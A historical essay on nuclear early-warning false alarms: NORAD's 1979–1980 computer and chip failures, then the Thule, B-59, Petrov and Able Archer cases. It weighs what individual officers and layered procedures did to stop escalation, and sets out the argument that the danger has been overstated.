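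All four posts received data directly from satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles. Only NORAD received data directly from the BMEWS radars, which watched for land-based missiles, and its computers sent a processed result to the other posts. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore check NORAD's count of submarine-launched missiles against two direct feeds, but could check a BMEWS count only against the satellites.

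The three levels of conference were called missile display, threat assessment and missile attack. A missile display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. Only a missile attack conference would have included the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 |
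| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers conferred about seven times a day for routine reasons, such as a harmless heat source or a repositioned sensor. About once every four days, they conferred over a possible threat to North America. There were 147 of these possible threats and 4 threat assessments, which suggests that about 3% of possible threats went on to an assessment. This is a rough figure, because in November 1979 the Pentagon's duty officer seems to have called a threat assessment straight away, and that case may not belong among the 147.

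A larger gap in the counts is that nobody recorded false data from computer or communications equipment faults before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought such data might occur two or three times a year. The most serious alarms of the period came from inside the computer system, but no reliable total of such faults exists to compare them with.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists five threat assessments because it includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, because a White House memo written on the afternoon of the alarm, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the response below the level of a threat assessment, and NORAD's chronology records only a display conference. GAO also attributes the March 1980 alarm to a radar that its own list links to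 October 1979.

None of the four threat assessments led to a missile attack conference. If $q$ is the chance that one does, the chance of seeing none in four is $(1-q)^4$. This falls below 5% only when $q$ exceeds about 53%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record rules out only values of $q$ above that limit. Counting 6 June as a fifth case lowers the limit to 45%. Treating all 147 possible threats as trials gives a limit of 2% per possible threat, but that rate would still produce about two missile attack conferences a year. The senators add that nobody had ever convened one, which extends the record to earlier years, but they give no counts for those years.

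The calculation also treats the four cases as repeats of one test, although the sensors had detected real objects in two of them and nothing in the other two.

### A falling rocket and a Soviet exercise

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon brought Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, into a threat assessment conference. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported the launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

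Odom thought that the duty officer should technically have started a different call, the one for accidental or unexplained launches, which would have included Brzezinski, the defence secretary and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officers considered starting that call but held off. Jones was evidently not on the line, although Hart and Goldwater list the chairman among the people brought in for a threat assessment. The call left Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

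The alarm of 15 March 1980 (still the evening of 14 March in Washington) was set off by four real missiles, which Soviet submarines fired from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. NORAD's computers draw a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and one fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, until tracking showed the missiles coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that the officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent. He also recorded that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and that the president's airborne command post started rolling as the conference began.

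In the March alarm, officers had to keep tracking the missile to learn where it was going. Dual phenomenology could not have settled that question, because agreement between two sensors can confirm a launch but not the missile's destination.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing software on the computers that also handled live warnings. A simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software had moved into the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the fault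 or say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

NORAD already knew about the hazard. Its officers later told Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get one because of a lack of funds.

The simulation depicted a coherent mass attack, with 1,400 missiles on the screens according to the National Security Archive. In a memo to Carter that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the display as false and were right to start the alerting procedures. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds from the sensors did not match the display. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no matching launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched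 missiles on NORAD's screen.

Brown says the officers judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the first test data. The two times may refer to different steps. A headline on the National Security Archive's documents says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with either account and is probably a mistake.

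By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown admitted that "mistakes were made" and promised to clarify who could launch such aircraft and when. He also wrote that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any US nuclear force.

*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives a different account, in which missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown's memo deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks of the alarm, for a president who could have checked it. But Brown also had a reason to defend the system. And by June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. If those instructions already applied in November 1979, Wright's account is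 more plausible.

### The 3 a.m. call and the Soviet protest

The best-known story about 9 November comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later ran the CIA. Gates recalls Brzezinski telling him that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

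This may not have happened on 9 November. Gates was repeating a conversation, and three calls with a growing missile count are hard to reconcile with an alarm that officers began to doubt within a minute. The details better match the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and put figures such as 200, 220 and 2,020 on the screens. Odom also had his four o'clock call in October 1979. Brzezinski may have combined several nights in memory, or Gates may have given the wrong date for a real call. The story is therefore weak evidence that the November alarm came within a minute of reaching the president.

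Days after the press reported the alarm, the Soviet ambassador brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Leonid Brezhnev, which Vance (1979) passed to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He objected partly because, according to reports, neither the president nor the defence secretary had learned of it at the time, which meant the world could reach the edge of a precipice without its leaders knowing. He wrote that such errors had to be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

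Odom dismissed Brezhnev's message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" against NATO's coming decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe, and urged a sharp answer (Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*). Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. The US reply of 4 December called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". The alarm caused a diplomatic dispute, but these papers show no sign that Soviet forces reacted to it. The National Security Archive says it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything before the newspapers reported the alarm.

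### One chip and three alarms

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a component in the computer that assembled these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each post. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they showed no attack, and its officers had no way to see what they were sending.

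On 28 May Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers recognised an anomaly and moved no forces.

The fault returned on 3 June and lasted half an hour. The timings below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Department of Defense memo that Brown sent Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
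| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from BMEWS |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
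| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command's officers telephoned NORAD as soon as the first missiles appeared on their screen, and NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. The bomber crews started their engines anyway, as the rules required. When the screen cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed in their aircraft. Meanwhile, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for takeoff. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the Pentagon's watch officer held it there because the missiles had disappeared from his own screen.

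Hart and Goldwater report that all four posts were convinced that the data were false before the threat assessment conference began. The Pentagon's duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a threat assessment conference was also a standing signal for Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post. As a result, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. Brown's memo mentions the takeoff before NORAD's assessment, but the National Security Archive supports the senators' order of events, citing a NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Budura also records that Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles in the last minutes of the conference.

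The officers had three good reasons to distrust the screens. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not change as they would in a real attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers. In November, only the lack of sensor detections had helped much, because the simulation followed a plausible plan of attack and went to every post.

NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, and the error recurred at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Its crews again went to their aircraft and started engines, although everyone involved had learned three days earlier that the system could show missiles when none had been launched. Software that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat of the error failed to stop it. The Pentagon called a display conference within two minutes, NORAD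 immediately reported no confidence in the data, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

Investigators attributed all three alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit, but they were not completely certain. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again.

### What changed afterwards

NORAD and Strategic Air Command did more than replace the faulty chip. A new chip alone would have removed the immediate cause but left the system vulnerable to other faults.

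| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on live computers | A separate test centre, partly in use from September 1980 |
| NORAD could not see its outgoing messages | A display of them in its command post, and an alarm for any attack message |
| The line check looked like an attack warning with zeros in it | A new format that reports only the state of the line |
| Errors could enter while a computer prepared a message | Software that checks the outgoing message against the original |
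| Command posts could see different data without knowing it | A permanently open telephone link between them |
| Bomber crews started engines on any sign of attack | A duty to compare sources first, under most conditions |

The last change affected the use of force most directly. Previously, a missile count from NORAD's computer was enough to send the crews to their aircraft, even if no sensor reported an attack. Under the new rule, as Budura describes it, Strategic Air Command would not act until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack. None of the false displays of May and June 1980 would have met that standard. However, the rule also meant that the bombers would start later in a real attack.

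NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which protects against common-cause failure better than an identical one would. The backup lacked some of the displays that officers used to assess an attack in detail.

These repairs fixed known faults, but others kept appearing. In November 1979, Brown had assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the chance of a repeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980, during tests at a new Pave Paws radar on the West Coast, a simulated target was mistaken for a real one while a NORAD general was present. The site was not yet operational, so the mistake did not count as a valid warning.

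Hart and Goldwater thought the underlying problem was management. Three Air Force commands jointly maintained the warning system, and a fourth developed new equipment for it. The military also had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as its payroll computers. GAO agreed that management was divided but found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the failures. It attributed the false alerts to procedural errors and software design, and it attributed years of delay to fragmented control and unsuitable standard computers. At one stage, eight contractors worked under four Air Force offices, and only one of those offices was at NORAD.

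Progress in fixing the system was slow. In March 1982, NZPA-Reuter reported that a House committee had found it "dangerously obsolete", with serious computer problems persisting despite the Pentagon's promises. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (September 1985) reported to Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the false events but that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those of other commands still processed data differently. The main command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, a need GAO had raised at least four years earlier, and modern computers would not arrive before 1992. But GAO also found that NORAD had added redundant systems to cover possible failures.

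Blair also reports that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The new rules may be the reason, but without published counts it is equally possible that the later faults were minor.

### Safety or luck

The senators concluded that "in no way" had the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. The machines had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown had gone further in November, telling Carter that "the systems worked as designed". But in June he wrote that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation "very serious", though he still trusted people to catch mistakes.

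Sagan is more pessimistic about the same events, arguing that they could have turned out worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if political tension had made officers more willing to believe it. He also accuses officials of blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape for flaws in the design of the command system. Wright credits the outcome partly to luck, and Shulman complained at the time that "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

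The senators' counts allow a rough test of the coincidence argument. If conferences were spread evenly over the eighteen months, a half-hour alarm like that of 3 June had about a 13% chance of overlapping with the start of a routine conference and about a 0.6% chance of overlapping with the start of one called for a possible threat. In peacetime, then, the sensors were normally silent, and this owed little to luck. Officers could not have counted on that silence in a crisis, with both sides moving and testing forces.

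By June 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and US-Soviet relations were much worse than in November 1979, yet officers doubted the false data just as quickly. This is some evidence against the idea that they stayed calm only because political tension was low. The evidence is limited because the June data were easier to recognise as false than the November simulation, and because US and Soviet forces were not in direct confrontation.

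The evidence that officials learned from the failures is mixed. They did more than replace a chip, since the new message format changed the system's design and Strategic Air Command's new rule changed its procedures. But they built the separate test centre only after two serious failures, even though NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the first.

Blair objects that safeguards higher in the chain of command, such as confirming that an attack is real, weakened in the late 1970s, when launch on warning became an option in US war plans. The events of 1979–1980 don't test this claim, because no alarm led to a missile attack conference. They therefore don't show how a president would have treated a warning that people at lower levels had accepted as real.

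The record also does not show how well the layers would have handled a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead somebody to ignore a true one.

The layers did not prevent smaller reactions. Fighters took off in November, bomber crews started their engines twice in June, and the Pacific command post flew for hours although there was no attack. The June engine starts were miscalculated escalation, although mild and reversible. Hart and Goldwater defended them as prudent, but whether they were safe depended on how the Soviet Union would interpret them. When journalists asked in June 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one and start a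 chain reaction, a US defence official could not assure them that it would not, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

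## Single officers who held back an alarm or a weapon

In 1979 and 1980, groups of American officers exposed false alarms by comparing their screens. Popular histories of nuclear close calls more often credit one person. Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that individuals have "saved the day" several times, often by disobeying protocol and political guidance. If that is right, people who ignored the layers of checks have protected the world more than the checks have, and stricter procedures could make things worse.

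The best-known cases are a radar alarm in 1960, a Soviet submarine in 1962, a Soviet satellite alarm in 1983 and a NATO exercise six weeks later. What the rules required matters in each case, because an officer who uses judgement the rules allow is part of the institutional design.

### Moonrise over Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack on North America. The radar had been in service for only a few days. NORAD's equipment rated the attack as almost certain, with a probability usually given as 99.9%.

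The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. The equipment matched the Moon's echoes to these later pulses, which made the Moon look like a group of objects at missile range.

NORAD's job was to judge the warning and inform those who would decide on a response. It could not check the radar against another type of sensor because the United States did not yet have working warning satellites. Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the deputy commander, was the senior officer available. He asked where the Soviet leader was and learned that Nikita Khrushchev was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. A Soviet attack while Khrushchev was there made little sense, so Slemon doubted the radar. No missiles arrived,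 and engineers changed the system to reject echoes from the Moon.

If Slemon had believed the radar, someone else would still have had to order a strike, because NORAD did not control the bombers and missiles that would have retaliated. The story became public within months, but the 99.9% figure and the question about Khrushchev come from journalists' retellings, so they are less reliable than the memos on the 1980 alarms.

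Slemon acted within the rules. The design put an officer between the radar and the response and let him use information that the radar could not provide. But he was lucky that the information was so reassuring. The echoes would have been harder to dismiss if Khrushchev had been in Moscow during a crisis over Berlin.

### Vasily Arkhipov and submarine B-59, 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba on 1 October 1962. According to the submarine brigade's report, each carried 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. By late October, American ships and aircraft were hunting them and dropping small explosive charges to signal them to surface.

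The brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, was aboard B-59. In his 1997 Moscow talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C near the diesel engines. Sailors were fainting. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, and the crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio.

B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October with exhausted batteries. Arkhipov said aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 cannon shells. The Americans wanted the submarine to identify itself, but its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could easily have thought they were attacking.

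The captain's battle instructions, as Arkhipov quoted them, allowed conventional weapons on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief or if the submarine came under armed attack. He did not quote any rule on the nuclear torpedo. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet nuclear use generally required authorisation from the high command. But the navy gave crews custody of nuclear torpedoes once they were aboard, and nuclear weapons did not yet have locks that could block unauthorised use, so only the crew could enforce whatever rule applied.

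Two accounts of what happened next conflict. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio-intercept team, gave one of them to the journalist Mozgovoi, who published it in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's account, the submarine was still underwater when Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now" and die without disgracing the navy. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

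The other account comes from a 2012 National Security Archive interview with Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another of the four submarines. In Ketov's account, B-59 had already surfaced when Savitsky, on the conning tower, thought that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

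Ketov was not aboard B-59. Orlov and two other crew members supported the claim that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by the time the story became public. American deck logs confirm the pursuit and the surfacing, but the Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive's collection calls Orlov's description of the order "controversial", and some of the other submarine commanders reportedly did not believe that Savitsky would have given it.

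Arkhipov was the only eyewitness from the tower to speak publicly, and he did not claim to have stopped anyone. He said the searchlights left the captain, Savitsky, physically unable to give orders, and that when Savitsky could see again, it was clear the aircraft was firing past the submarine. He mentioned an emergency dive only as something that could have happened. The National Security Archive treats this as implicit confirmation of the story. It could equally be a denial, though Arkhipov wanted to protect the navy's reputation and was angry that a newspaper had published the story.

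There is poor evidence for the claim, made in many retellings, that the torpedo could not be fired without Arkhipov's consent. An encyclopedia article, *Soviet submarine B-59*, states that Savitsky, Maslennikov and Arkhipov all had to agree. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the captain and political officer would normally have been enough, but that Arkhipov, aboard "by coincidence", was entitled to a say. Neither Arkhipov's talk nor the National Security Archive's account mentions such a rule, and Orlov described only a consultation. Arkhipov's seniority as the brigade's chief of staff gave him influence over Savitsky, but he could sail on only one of the four submarines.

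Nobody in Moscow could have intervened in time, so the remaining safeguards were all aboard the submarine. Maslennikov could have objected, and the torpedo officer could have refused or delayed.

According to the National Security Archive, a report that the commanders drafted for their superiors in December 1962 claimed that American forces had fired a torpedo at another submarine, B-36, and missed. If B-36's captain believed this, he had more reason to shoot than Savitsky did, yet he held fire even though Arkhipov was not aboard. The commanders may have exaggerated the danger to excuse being caught, and one captain's restraint is weak evidence about the others. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concludes that conditions might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

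In Ketov's version, institutional design did almost nothing to prevent escalation. Moscow sent nuclear torpedoes without locks into a confrontation, under captains it could barely reach, and a blocked stairway and a calm colleague compensated for the missing safeguards. In Orlov's version, the main check was Savitsky's own restraint. Arkhipov does not disobey an order in either version.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

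Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow, reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it reported several more, five in the usual account, and raised the warning to "missile attack". Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators could also view the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

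According to Podvig, who draws on an interview with Petrov and the memoirs of a senior Soviet general, the computer automatically sent the alarm to the next command centre, and it apparently reached the General Staff, the top of the military chain. Petrov's assessment then went up the same chain. Popular accounts often say that Petrov kept the alarm to himself, but by Podvig's account he could not have done so.

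The Soviet design guarded against missed attacks by sending alarms up the chain of command without anyone's approval, and it relied on officers to send their judgement afterwards. The human check therefore could not block an alarm, as a check in series would. If Petrov had done nothing, his superiors would have had the alarm but no assessment from the people best placed to judge it.

It is less clear whether Petrov's instructions required him to confirm the alarm. He said in 2013 that colleagues with purely military training would have reported a missile launch. But his superiors praised him at first, and the reprimand he later received was for failing to keep the log. The visual check would also have served little purpose if duty officers were expected to confirm every computer warning.

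#### What Petrov added to the sensor

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought an attack without warning was unlikely despite the tension, and that a real one would involve far more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system was also new. The military had formally accepted it only nine months earlier, and operators knew it produced false alarms.

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a fault, because an attacker who fired only five would leave most Soviet weapons ready to retaliate. To use invented figures, if one such alarm in a hundred was real, and half of all faults but only 2% of real attacks would show so few missiles, the count alone would reduce the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 0.04%. The computer counted the missiles correctly by its own rules, but it had no information about how the United States would start a war.

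Many accounts add that ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm in the first few minutes. Soviet radars could not see over the horizon, so they would have detected nothing that early in a real attack either. The lack of a detection would have become convincing only after enough time had passed for missiles to come into view.

The visual check used images from the same satellites as the alarm, so it could expose faulty software but not a faulty sensor. A commission that reported to the defence minister reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, so having a person look at the raw picture was a suitable check on this fault.

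Petrov's reasoning could also have led him to dismiss a real attack. Soviet planners feared a strike on their leadership, and such a strike might have needed only a few missiles. He later said he was never certain the alarm was false.

#### What his superiors would have done

Podvig's account of Soviet procedure shows how much stood between Petrov and a launch.

| Layer | Role after a satellite alarm |
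|---|---|
| Serpukhov-15 | Checks the alarm and reports its assessment |
| Early-warning army's command post | Adds its own assessment |
| Air Defence Forces' main command centre | Passes any warning to the General Staff |
| General Staff's command centre | Validates the alarm and calls the leadership |
| Political and military leaders | Confer and may issue a "preliminary command" |
| The same leaders | Wait for evidence of nuclear explosions, then decide whether to retaliate |

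In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels for such an order but did not order a launch. Leaders would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering one. Since around 1970, the Soviet Union had planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but still expected explosions to come first.

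If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the alarm, the commanders above him would have had several minutes to compare it with the radars, which would have continued to detect nothing. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and that the most serious step open to them was the preliminary command. Issuing it would still have been miscalculated escalation, since a software error would have led them to remove a barrier to launch. But it would not have started a nuclear war unless something else went wrong.

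Blair, who was more worried, described the Soviet system of 1983 as geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly. He thought that leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if told that an attack was under way. Podvig's reconstruction is more detailed, and two earlier alarms support it. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979, a radar system treated a simulated American missile, used for calibration, as real. Neither alarm activated the procedure for retaliation.

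Still, Podvig's evidence has gaps. He notes that almost no Soviet documents on such incidents exist, and much of what historians know about Petrov's thinking comes from Petrov himself. There is no sign that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but few records exist that could show whether it did. Both earlier alarms also came in calmer years.

Petrov's judgement was good and helped his superiors reach the right conclusion. The claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war assumes that every layer above him would have failed, and there is no evidence that any of them was about to.

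### Leonard Perroots and Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Chatham House compares it with Petrov's alarm because both happened in the same tense autumn. The exercise itself was the false indication, because Soviet intelligence might have mistaken it for preparations for a real attack.

That year's exercise had a new message format and periods of radio silence. Planners had wanted President Reagan to take part, but his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, rejected the idea because of how it might look. Moscow had already told its agents to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, as part of an intelligence programme called RYaN.

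During the exercise, American intelligence saw Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland raise their readiness. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, later wrote that Soviet commanders had ordered crews to load nuclear warheads onto some aircraft. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, about the unusual activity, but advised waiting to see whether it stopped when the exercise ended. Minter did not raise the alert level. The exercise finished on 11 November, and the Soviet activity subsided.

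The Soviet activity was real, not a false alarm, and Perroots had to decide what it meant. Raising the alert would have been an ordinary precaution, but Soviet officers could have taken it as confirmation that the exercise was a cover for an attack. Nothing in the declassified accounts suggests that a rule required him to recommend a higher alert. As an adviser, he also could not prevent one, since Minter, NATO's commanders and political leaders could each have decided against his advice.

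The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, examined the episode in 1990. It praised Perroots but called his decision "fortuitous", because he had acted on instinct rather than informed guidance. The procedures allowed him to recommend restraint, but American intelligence had not told him how frightened the Soviet leadership might be.

How much Perroots prevented depends on what Soviet leaders believed, and historians disagree about that. In a memorandum written as he retired in 1989 and released by the State Department in 2021, he argued that a precautionary American alert could have led to nuclear war. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, came to think that Soviet leaders had considered a NATO attack at least possible. But a CIA assessment of May 1984 concluded that they had seen no genuine danger of imminent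 conflict. Marshal Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the General Staff at the time, said he had never heard of Able Archer. The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the exercise did not nearly cause a war. Many of the Soviet records that could settle the matter remain closed.

Even if Miles is right, an American alert could have prompted another Soviet alert, so Perroots's advice probably lowered the chance of further escalation. It is much less certain that the advice prevented a war.

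### Why the famous cases cannot give a success rate

None of the four men clearly broke a rule. Slemon, Petrov and Perroots had jobs that called for judgement, and Arkhipov's role is uncertain. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that disobedience has kept the peace. They suggest that officers who are free to use their judgement can correct a machine's mistakes, but they cannot show how often this happens.

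Cases of a single officer holding back an alarm or a weapon become known only when the incident is serious enough to remember, someone stops it, and a witness talks. The submarine commanders kept B-59's story quiet for almost 40 years. Petrov's became known in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. An officer who passed a false alarm to a superior, who dismissed it an hour later, would have had little reason to write a memoir about it.

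Four officers who stopped an alarm could be the only four who faced one, or they could be four out of four hundred. In the second case, the layers above them would have stopped nearly all the false alarms. Nobody has counted how often officers have passed false alarms upward, so we cannot tell which is closer to the truth. Bennett suggests comparing close calls with cases in which leaders stayed much further from using nuclear weapons. This could help identify what makes a case dangerous, but it would not show how often officers passed false alarms upward.

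Scattered evidence shows that officers and agents do pass on false warnings. The Far East radar alarm of 1978 reached the General Staff, and Podvig reports that satellite alarms got there "with some regularity". Under RYaN, the KGB officers abroad, who were closest to the evidence, were extremely sceptical that NATO would strike first. They were right, but their judgement did not reach the leadership because Moscow had told them to report what they observed and leave out their own analysis. During Able Archer, Moscow sent its officers an urgent telegram reporting a non-existent alert at American bases.

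In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, one of them obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. If the centres decided independently, one in thirty is compatible with a true rate of obeying anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. Their decisions may not have been independent, since officers could have telephoned each other.

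This is better evidence of useful disobedience than any of the famous cases because it includes the people who complied. It also shows the drawback of such disobedience, since some of the same officers might have doubted a real order.

### The argument that the danger is overstated

Some scholars think the literature on close calls has made nuclear war seem much nearer than it was. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, reviews the incidents since 1945 and concludes that none came close to nuclear war. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) points out that states have built far more destructive weapons and new ways of delivering them, eight more countries have acquired the bomb, and nuclear-armed states have gone through many crises and even wars, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat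 of thermonuclear war.

Podvig explains why a technical malfunction can be alarming without coming close to causing a war. For a false alarm to lead to war, several command centres, not just one officer, would have to believe it. It would also have to hold up against data from other sensors, and leaders would have to take an irreversible step based on data that everyone knows to be unreliable. Soviet leaders had little reason to hurry, because they expected enough weapons to survive an attack. They also expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so an attack without warning would have seemed suspicious.

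The way these stories develop also supports the sceptics. Memoirs and films need a decisive moment, so they turn an officer who filed a correct report into the man who saved the world. They leave out later safeguards because those never had to act. In both Petrov's case and the 1980 NORAD alarms, the better-documented version is less dramatic than the famous one.

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that scholars and officials are too confident that nuclear crises can be managed. He uses new material on the Cuban missile crisis to challenge the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear and that fear automatically produces caution. If caution is not automatic, some good outcomes may have been luck, and a long run of them can create false confidence. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a constant annual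 risk as high as 3.6%.

The sceptics are most convincing about warning systems in peacetime. For Thule and Serpukhov-15, they can point out that the warning systems had further layers and that leaders had reasons to wait. Podvig himself thinks some danger remains, citing the complexity and tight coupling that Perrow blamed for accidents. Russia's published doctrine now also allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig doubts that Russia's basic procedures have changed.

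Their argument is much weaker for B-59, because the submarine's captain, Savitsky, had an unlocked nuclear torpedo and did not need to convince a General Staff to fire it. If he did call for it, only a few exhausted men on the same boat could have prevented a mistaken launch, and they had the same poor information he did.

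## Accidents in which people approved the wrong action

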